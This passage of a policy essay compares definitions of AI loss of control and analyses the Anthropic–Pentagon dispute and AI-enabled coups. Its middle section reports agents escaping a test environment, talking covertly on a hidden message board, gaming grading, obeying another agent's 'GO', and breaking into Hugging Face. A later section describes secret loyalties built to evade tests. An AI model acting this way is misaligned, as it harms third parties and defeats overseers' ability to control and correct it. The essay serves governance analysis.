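The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets a much lower threshold, with no minimum for harm or duration. It covers risks that arise when people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which are roughly the abilities that a corrigible system would preserve. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety Report, also chaired one of the Code's working groups. The Code is voluntary, but the underlying EU rules are binding. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them.

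Somani and colleagues' 2025 report on emergency preparedness, published by the American research institute RAND, describes situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the EU wording and adds two kinds of behaviour: evading the controls of a developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The additions probably reflect California's law on advanced AI, which OpenAI also wrote the framework to satisfy. Other companies focus on what their models can do or tend to do. According to Chin and colleagues, Google DeepMind's 2025 framework covers models' potential to undermine human control, and xAI measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what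 they want to hear).

| Source | What it describes | Event, condition or property |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI outside anyone's control, with control very costly or impossible to regain | Lasting condition |
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | People unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Condition, possibly brief |
| RAND | Oversight failing to constrain an AI, with potentially catastrophic results | Event |
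| OpenAI | The EU condition, plus evasion or conduct that would be a serious crime | Condition or event |
| Google DeepMind and xAI | Capabilities or tendencies that could undermine control | Property of a system |

If a munition's software would evade a recall order, the munition has a dangerous property even in storage. Ignoring the order in flight is an event, and if nobody can stop the munition afterwards, the result is a lasting condition. Testers can look for the property in advance, but an inquiry can usually establish only that the event happened.

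OpenAI's framework defines loss of control as a situation, but it grades models by their capabilities, including deception. At the lowest tier, a model deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. At the middle tier, it does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection. At the highest tier, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI describes most of this scale as exploratory.

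### The Playbook's scale

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared definitions from the literature on AI and found that they differed too much to yield a common one. They then looked to older industries, where the phrase could mean a car swerving from its driver's path, a missing source of radiation or an enemy taking over a weapon. The defence sector alone had several meanings. So they searched 130 works on AI for concrete scenarios and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

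They place each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping both the AI system and whatever it has set in motion. For example, engineers might disconnect a program within minutes but need much longer to contain the power failures it caused.

The scale has three degrees, each of which could occur in a military setting:

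- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. A munition ignores a recall order and crashes in an empty field.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. AI systems that coordinate two rival armies turn a border clash into weeks of mutual bombing before the governments manage to disconnect them.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. A system in charge of nuclear weapons launches them on a false warning, and nobody survives the nuclear winter that follows.

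In the nuclear example, the harm persists, but the AI system might be destroyed within the hour. The Safety Report's definition seems to require a system that keeps operating.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between a deviation and loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They took the highest threshold in a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, $1 billion for a cyberattack on data, and adjusted it for inflation. The assessment's threshold for a cyberattack on physical infrastructure was only $100 million. An AI system that did $500 million of damage to power stations would therefore count as a national-level event in the US assessment but as a deviation in the Playbook.

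A scenario's score on each axis is 100 × log₁₀(*cost*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), with *cost* in dollars, so $550 trillion scores 100. The $1.4 billion boundary scores 62. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion and scores 71. Eight of the 12 count as bounded, and the other four end in human extinction.

The main weakness is that Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for both axes. Every scenario therefore has equal scores for severity and persistence, and the graph cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or mild but nearly impossible to stop. Economic cost is also an imperfect measure, as they acknowledge, and a particularly poor one for armed forces. Few commanders would call a misdirected strike that kills 40 friendly soldiers a deviation, but it would count as one because it is over in seconds and costs far less than $1.4 billion.

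### Limiting what a system can reach

The Playbook's practical advice does not depend on the cost estimates. Researchers disagree about which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control and at what level they become dangerous, so Stix and colleagues concentrate on three things that people can decide before using a system.

The deployment context combines a task and a setting. An army risks much less by using software to transliterate archive documents than by using it in an active targeting system. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction would have severe effects and would probably spread before anyone could respond. Stix and colleagues would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

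Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has to affect the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are what people authorise it to do with them. A planning agent might have a data link to an artillery battery for checking ammunition stocks, but no permission to send fire orders. Stix and colleagues recommend granting only what the task requires. They also warn that a future system might persuade poorly informed users to grant it more.

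These limits are sensible, but they make agents less useful. An agent that cannot send fire orders, for example, cannot make the guns respond faster. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to weaken such limits until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which capable systems have enough access to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so even perfectly aligned systems would not be entirely safe.

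They argue that most paths from this state eventually lead to loss of control, but they give no probabilities. To use an invented figure, a 1 per cent risk each year gives about a 39 per cent chance of loss of control over 50 years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The conclusion therefore depends on whether safeguards improve fast enough to keep reducing the annual risk.

### Sudden and gradual loss

The Playbook leaves out the gradual loss of human influence because its outcome is too uncertain to quantify. The Safety Report separates active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss, in which people come to rely on them too much. It concentrates on active loss, while the Singapore Consensus covers both. Active loss is often sudden, but a system could also weaken its safeguards over months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* considers gradual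 loss more likely.

Suppose an army lets software assign targets to its artillery. At first, officers check each assignment. Five years later, the army no longer trains them to assign targets themselves. After ten years, enemy guns respond so quickly that a headquarters that switched the software off would lose the next battle. Nobody has disobeyed an order, and the switch still works. Under the EU definition, the army has kept the ability to shut the software down, even though using it would mean defeat. The Safety Report's phrase "extremely costly" fits this case better, but it is doubtful whether software that officers can switch off at any moment is outside their control.

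There is some evidence that handing over a task makes it harder to take back. The Safety Report cites a clinical study in which doctors became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without AI after they had used it for several months. This is one study of one skill, and practice may reverse the loss.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this concern to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In their account, people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. The argument has six steps:

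1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI will be able to take over more and more of these roles.
3. Competition pushes companies and governments to let it do so, including those that would prefer not to.
4. As institutions come to need people less, votes and consumer choices influence them less, and the institutions drift away from what people want.
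5. Drift in one area reinforces drift in the others. For example, wealth from automated companies can buy political influence and shape public opinion.
6. In the end, people can no longer influence outcomes in any meaningful way, and they cannot reverse the process.

The first step is open to a historical objection, since being needed neither guarantees good treatment nor is always necessary for it. Slave societies depended heavily on people they treated appallingly, and many rich countries support pensioners who no longer work. The weaker premise that people who can withdraw their labour have some leverage is more convincing. For example, a government that needs soldiers to fire on a crowd runs the risk that they will refuse, which obedient autonomous weapons would remove.

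Evidence for the second step was limited in early 2026. The Safety Report cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment, although other studies found fewer jobs for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. The long-term outcome is hard to predict from these early effects, and economists still disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all work more cheaply than people.

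The third step is plausible, especially for armies, but laws and treaties sometimes restrain competition. A critic could object to the fourth and fifth steps that well-aligned AI systems would warn people about the drift and help them organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues could persuasively reply that a loyal AI adviser would help each company compete even if all of them would be better off slowing down. The problem would then be one of cooperation between people, which alignment alone would not solve.

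The last step depends heavily on the second. People have taken power back from entrenched institutions, often through strikes, mutinies and mass refusal to cooperate. Those methods stop working if AI can replace the people who refuse, but if it can replace only some of them, the process is probably reversible. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's.

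### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of AI agents got out of their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets developers share AI models and data. OpenAI, which developed the agents, gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

During May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. In many training runs, the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to get online and to leave each other messages on a message board. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Engineers rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the board, and resumed testing. By 8 July the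 agents had built a new board.

The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck began looking for solutions on other companies' systems, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and were able to read 956 stored secrets.

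Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the whole operation to an autonomous AI agent system. The company found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July and began stopping the test runs. It linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the incident "possibly the first of its kind", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

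Some agents read the message board and refused to take part. One hesitated because its task did not authorise an attack on Hugging Face, but went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority over it. Many agents already had the answer they needed but carried on because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade the test. OpenAI's explanation, which does not mention a drive to survive, is that the agents cheated to get better scores, persisted with apparently impossible tasks, communicated without authorisation and adopted each other's goals.

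These tests ran without the safeguards that protect OpenAI's public products. OpenAI later found that using the software and instructions that surround the public version of ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made these estimates in hindsight and has an interest in showing that the problem can be fixed. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' alignment on the same day as OpenAI's account.

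### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy.

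OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default is the opposite of the one in an overloaded targeting cell that approves any strike it has no time to check.

The new measures did not prevent another escape. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that in September, an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. In response, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a kill switch also failed. If so, that failure was arguably more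 serious than the escape, because people rely on shutdown when other barriers fail.

This pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes new offline environments for training and evaluation, and tests in which the company's strongest models tried to break out of them.

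### Was the break-in loss of control?

Read literally, the EU definition covers the July incident. OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents, which ignored the limits of their task for days. Shutdown apparently worked once staff tried it, but for most of that time they did not know about the problem. OpenAI's definition fits even more clearly, since the agents evaded the company's controls, and copying private data might qualify as theft if a human did it.

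The break-in was the kind of event that OpenAI's framework and the EU Code describe, but it was probably too small for either to cover. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The EU Code covers "systemic" risks, which must have a significant impact on the European market. Stix and colleagues argue on this basis that the Code's definition of loss of control should exclude minor cases.

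The incident does not meet the Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI regained control within days of the alert and could absorb the losses. The report said in February 2026 that AI could not yet operate autonomously for long enough to cause loss of control, and that it had disabled oversight only in laboratory simulations. The incident weakens that reassurance, because agents got past real controls five months later and pursued their own plans for more than a week.

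It is unclear whether this case meets RAND's definition. Human oversight clearly failed, with unintended consequences, but it is debatable whether they were "potentially catastrophic". Agents with the same access to a hospital network might have done far more damage.

On the Playbook's scale, the break-in is almost certainly a deviation rather than loss of control. Nobody has published a total cost, but the known damage is far below $1.4 billion. The problem may have been more persistent than the cost suggests. OpenAI had already erased the message board once, without recognising what it was, and the agents had rebuilt it within days. Stix and colleagues allow that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse, and OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It describes "real loss of control" as something more capable models could cause, even though its own framework arguably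 covers this incident.

OpenAI's capability tiers would have been a poor guide to this incident. A model reaches the middle tier only if it can reliably evade monitoring, but these agents did not need that ability because OpenAI was not running its monitors on the tests. A developer's control depends on the safeguards it actually uses as well as on the model.

### Is the term too loose to guide policy?

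A sceptic could argue from these conflicting verdicts that the term is useless for policy. Under the broadest reading of the EU definition, it covers a coding agent that deleted a company's database against instructions and a shopping agent that bought something without asking. Under the strictest reading of the Safety Report's definition, it can mean human extinction. A US Senate bill introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal applies the term to any AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". That might cover a chatbot that gives a long answer when asked for a short one, depending on how a court read the rest of the bill's sentence.

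The definition matters because California law already lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must report. If companies interpret the term differently, their reports will not be comparable. Stix and colleagues also worry that using it for minor failures will make people sceptical of the serious danger.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) narrows the term by adopting the Safety Report's definition, because catastrophic cases call for a different and more urgent response. It then separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. This distinction is useful for planning but hard to apply during an incident. On 12 July, when the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI had not yet noticed, nobody could have known how difficult it would be to stop them.

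Another reply is to grade incidents, as the Playbook does. The Institute for Security and Technology also uses numbered levels, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. Officials can raise an incident's grade as they learn more, without first deciding whether it is "really" loss of control. The boundaries between grades will always be somewhat arbitrary, as they are between hurricane categories, which governments still find useful.

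Some of the most useful rules can be written without the term "loss of control". An army can deny a planning agent permission to send fire orders without predicting how the agent might use that permission, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies whether or not anyone calls the incident a loss of control.

The sceptic is therefore right that the phrase alone is too vague to trigger a legal duty, so each duty needs a definition that suits it. Emergency powers to shut down systems across an industry need a narrow definition, because using them by mistake would be very expensive. The definition for reporting rules should be broad, because regulators learn most from failures that people managed to contain. If developers had to report only what meets the Safety Report's definition, OpenAI would have had no loss of control to report in July.

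## Disputes over who should hold control

Definitions of control usually assume that everyone agrees who should have it. Military doctrine assigns it to the commander. Soares and colleagues' account of corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown, assigns it to the programmers. When an army uses a company's AI model, the commander and the programmers work for different organisations and may want different things. A conflict of this kind between Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court in 2026.

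### Two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the defence department allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. With these restrictions in place, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

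That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that these concerns were understandable but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to comply. If it still refused, he would treat Claude as a danger to national security by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the department exclude a supplier's products from its systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions.

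Amodei refused. A Pentagon spokesperson said the department wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons without human involvement, according to the Maryland radio station WFMD. If so, the dispute was more about who would decide than about any planned use.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory basis for the ban on contractors. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

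### The government's argument

Michael's memo and the government's court filings amount to this argument:

1. Commanders must be able to rely on their equipment for any lawful task.
2. The supplier of an AI model shapes what the model will do, and can change it.
3. Anthropic might use that power to impose its own limits on military operations.
4. The department might not detect or correct such a change in time.
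5. Keeping Claude would therefore give a company outside the chain of command influence over operations, and only excluding it would remove that influence.

Commanders need dependable equipment, but all equipment has limits, and they can plan around the limits they know about. Two prohibitions written into a contract are easier to plan around than a radio that fails at random. Planning is harder once contractors have built a model into software that many units use. The department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude.

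In a declaration for the government on 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems, or see what users ask. The government then focused on updates, where its case is stronger. Anthropic trains every new model, and the department has to keep upgrading because it cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber", as the appeals court put it in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). However, every developer has this power over updates, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model.

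The argument therefore depends on evidence about Anthropic itself, and the government relied mainly on three episodes. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version rather than the national security version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In early 2026 an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection, and there is no evidence that anyone tried to stop Claude's use.

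The third episode is the most damaging to Anthropic. Michael says its leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. Exceptions would have loosened the restrictions, but making a commander wait for a company's permission would have given someone outside the chain of command a say in the decision.

None of these episodes involves sabotage. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic had tried or planned to interfere with operations.

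The department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, and the government did not explain in its record why those tests would miss a harmful change. They might miss one if the model can recognise tests, because a developer could then train it to behave differently only in real operations. This risk applies to every developer, including whichever one replaces Anthropic.

Even if all the premises hold, they may justify only buying a different model, which both sides agree the department may do. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. Anthropic's lawyer argued at the appeal hearing that the government could simply stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government replied in the California case that this would leave Claude in other contractors' products. That is a real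 gap, though Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules also apply to subcontractors and that Michael had not raised the problem in his memo.

### The company's argument

Anthropic's emails and public statements support a different argument:

1. Claude cannot yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and mistakes could be grave.
2. AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law does not address, so a limit to "lawful" uses is not enough.
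3. The developer understands how its model fails better than the customer does.
4. Two limits agreed in advance leave military decisions to the military.
5. The developer may therefore make those limits a condition of supplying the model.

The concern about reliability was reasonable, and the Pentagon's own directive requires realistic testing before it fields an autonomous weapon. But the concern is a better argument for a performance standard than for a prohibition. The two sides could have agreed on tests that Claude would have to pass. Without such a condition, a prohibition could remain in the contract after the model had become reliable enough.

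Surveillance raises a question of legitimacy that better software would not resolve. Suppose an agency lawfully buys location records, shopping histories and public photographs. Its analysts could never combine them into a profile of every resident, but a model might. Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in a January essay. Someone could agree with him about the danger and still think elected legislators should close the gap in the law. Anthropic can reply that declining to sell something is not legislating, since the agency can go elsewhere. This reply is weaker if only a few companies make good enough models.

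Anthropic's claim to expertise is convincing about the model but less so about its military use. In January Amodei wrote that his proposals came from understanding Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's conduct of operations. But Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude or enforce the usage policy by technical means. Apart from any refusals trained into the model, the policy relies on the customer's promise to follow it. This weakens both sides' arguments, because the policy gave Anthropic less protection than its stand suggested and less of a veto than the Pentagon claimed.

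The hardest claim to defend is that limits set in advance don't interfere with military decisions. A drone swarm attacking a particular tank formation may start choosing targets by type if the tanks scatter. Somebody then has to decide whether the attack counts as "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic has a say in the operation if its interpretation prevails, but the limit may restrain the department very little if the department's interpretation does. A court could settle the meaning, but probably long after the attack.

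### What the courts decided

As Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, the government designated the company under two laws, so two courts heard the dispute. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that Congress meant it for covert acts and hacks, not for a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

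Anthropic remained excluded under the other law. A week later, Michael announced that it was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld that second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law behind it dates from 2018 and is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

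The judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, but the two courts differed over the government's motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the majority in Washington found that it had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

The majority's reasoning creates a problem for alignment. Developers train a model to refuse certain tasks to keep it under human control, but the majority treats that training as evidence that a supplier can deny the department use of a product. On that reading, training Claude to refuse to help make biological weapons might also count as manipulation. The main protection against absurd results would be the defense secretary's judgement about which risks matter.

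Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought words such as "sabotage" referred to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges declined in April to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, citing the danger of "judicial management of how, and through whom" the department obtains AI during a war. Retired senior officers and former service secretaries filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

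On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words described a narrower threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The full court had not decided whether to take the case when he wrote on 20 November.

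### Removing the supplier's switch

The White House has tried to settle the matter through contracts. NSPM-11, the June memorandum that also ordered a revision of the directive on autonomous weapons, requires contract clauses so that neither companies nor adversaries can block the use of an AI system, "disable or degrade" it, or significantly change it, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a ban on acting without federal approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although officials can grant waivers of up to a year.

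A rule about capability avoids the argument over Anthropic's motives. It also makes sense for most equipment, because no air force would want a manufacturer to be able to ground its aircraft in wartime. But developers sometimes need to stop their own systems, as OpenAI did in September. Under such a rule, a developer that found a serious fault in a military model would need the government's permission to withdraw it, and the government would need staff who understood the warning.

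It is also unclear how the clause applies to a model that refuses a task because of its training. The supplier has not changed the system since delivery, but its earlier training choices still prevent that use.

### An AI system that refuses an order

Soldiers sometimes have a duty to refuse an order. US military law presumes that orders are lawful, and soldiers who disobey risk being wrong. But obeying an order is no defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known it was unlawful. In 1971 a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 Vietnamese civilians at My Lai and rejected his claim that he was following orders.

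Suppose an officer orders an AI agent in charge of an armed drone to fire on shipwrecked sailors. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal one. The agent refuses, immediately tells the officer why, and remains willing to fly home or shut down. Whether the agent is under control depends on the definition of control.

| Definition | Under control? | Reason |
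|---|---|---|
| Joint doctrine: authority | Yes | The officer had no authority to order a crime |
| Joint doctrine: pressure to respond as directed | No | The agent did not respond as directed |
| U.S. Marine Corps: feedback | Yes | The officer learns of the refusal at once |
| Directive 3000.09 | Probably | No unintended engagement occurs, and the refusal is a failure only if the drone's makers and users did not want it |
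| Tracking and tracing | Yes, if someone understands the agent and can answer for it | The agent responds to relevant moral reasons |
| Soares and colleagues: corrigibility | Yes | The agent still accepts correction and shutdown |
| EU Code of Practice | Doubtful | The officer can shut the agent down but cannot reliably direct it |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes | People can stop or replace the agent |

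The U.S. Army's definition refers to the commander's intent, so whether an agent that defies an unlawful order is under control depends on which commander is meant. The agent defies the officer who gave the order, but presumably serves the intent of more senior commanders who want their forces to obey the law.

Most of these judgments would change if the agent did more than refuse. At My Lai, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and villagers and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked. The Army later gave him a medal. An AI agent that locked other crews out of their weapons to protect the sailors might be equally right, but it would be using force or deception against the people responsible for correcting it.

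Anthropic's published principles for Claude address this problem by ranking human oversight above ethics for now. Under them, Claude should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it, because its own values or beliefs may be mistaken. A model that follows this ranking could refuse the order that Calley obeyed, but probably could not intervene as Thompson did. Some massacres that a machine could have stopped would therefore go ahead, but the alternative is to trust every copy of the model to recognise a massacre correctly.

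Refusals can also be mistaken. Suppose 10 of 100,000 orders are manifestly unlawful, and an agent refuses nine of those but also wrongly refuses 0.1 per cent of the lawful orders. It will refuse about 100 lawful orders, so more than nine in ten of its refusals will be wrong. If one of those orders is to provide covering fire for a trapped platoon, soldiers may die. Sending each refusal to a second officer for review would turn most of these errors into delays and still prevent most of the crimes, as long as the second officer is not complicit.

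### Law-following AI

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose a general version of this duty in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that AI agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be crimes if a person did them. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent loyal only to its principal, the person whose instructions it follows. They want agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, to refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when the principal orders it. Language models can already read and reason about laws as people write them, so developers would not have to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues would also place legal duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights.

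A law-following model seems close to what the Pentagon demanded, since it would be available for all lawful uses. The difference is who judges what is lawful, which the Pentagon wanted to do itself. A model that rejected the advice of the Pentagon's lawyers would have the kind of veto Hegseth objected to, but it would offer little protection if it always accepted that advice. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers approved waterboarding and other brutal interrogation methods in opinions that the government later withdrew, and an agent that treated such opinions as final would have assisted with those interrogations.

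A law-following agent also does nothing about gaps in the law, which was Anthropic's worry about surveillance. And it can make a bad law more effective. A police state needs officers to enforce its rules, and some of them ignore violations. Well before today's language models, legal scholars such as Christina Mulligan and Michael Rich asked whether technology should ever make lawbreaking impossible. One reason for doubt is that disobedience sometimes exposes an unjust law and helps change it.

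O'Keefe and colleagues' focus on core constitutional and criminal law partly addresses this. An agent that refused to help with murder but tolerated jaywalking would leave plenty of room for disobedience. But that focus would not help where the government has already rewritten the constitution. The proposal is most useful in countries whose laws still restrain the people in power, and against plotters who have to break those laws to succeed.

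### An obedient system in the wrong hands

A fully obedient system would follow the plotters' orders too. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but officers of elite units would not storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the soldiers and officials whose help a coup needs. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which it might happen:

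- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state or government replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that answer to the leader personally.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone involved in building the systems trains them to serve a hidden master while they appear to work normally. Such systems could spread through an army before anyone noticed.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government control much better AI than anyone else has, and use it for hacking, strategy or weapons development.

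Replacing military commanders with copies of one AI model could make a coup more likely to succeed. Suppose a coup needs 20 units, and each commander independently has a 90 per cent chance of going along with it. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If all 20 units instead run copies of one model that has a 90 per cent chance of complying, and the copies all behave alike, the chance is 90 per cent. This calculation simplifies real coups, since officers influence each other's decisions and few coups need every unit. A model that reliably refuses would be valuable for the same reason, because all the copies would refuse together.

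Obedience in an AI system does not prevent a coup, because the plotters may be the system's rightful principals until the moment they act. A defence minister, for example, already has authority over the army. Corrigibility does not help either, because the programmers may be working for the plotters. A model that is both law-following and corrigible will refuse illegal orders only until someone with access to its training removes the refusal. A model that resisted this retraining might stop the coup, but alignment researchers most want to avoid such a system because it might also resist correction when it was wrong.

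Secret loyalty is a partial exception. A system that deceives its official programmers on behalf of someone else is not corrigible by them, so a corrigibility test could in principle expose it, but whoever planted the loyalty would try to keep it from showing up in tests.

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for institutions as well as models. Developers and governments would adopt rules to stop AI from assisting coups, including requirements that systems follow the law and refuse to plant secret loyalties in other systems. Independent groups would test whether models follow the rules and inspect them for secret loyalties. Better security would stop insiders from tampering with training or using unrestricted versions of the models. Companies would disclose what their models can do, and several independent bodies would have access to the most powerful ones. Armed forces would buy AI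 from more than one supplier and avoid giving any one person control of a large share of their systems.

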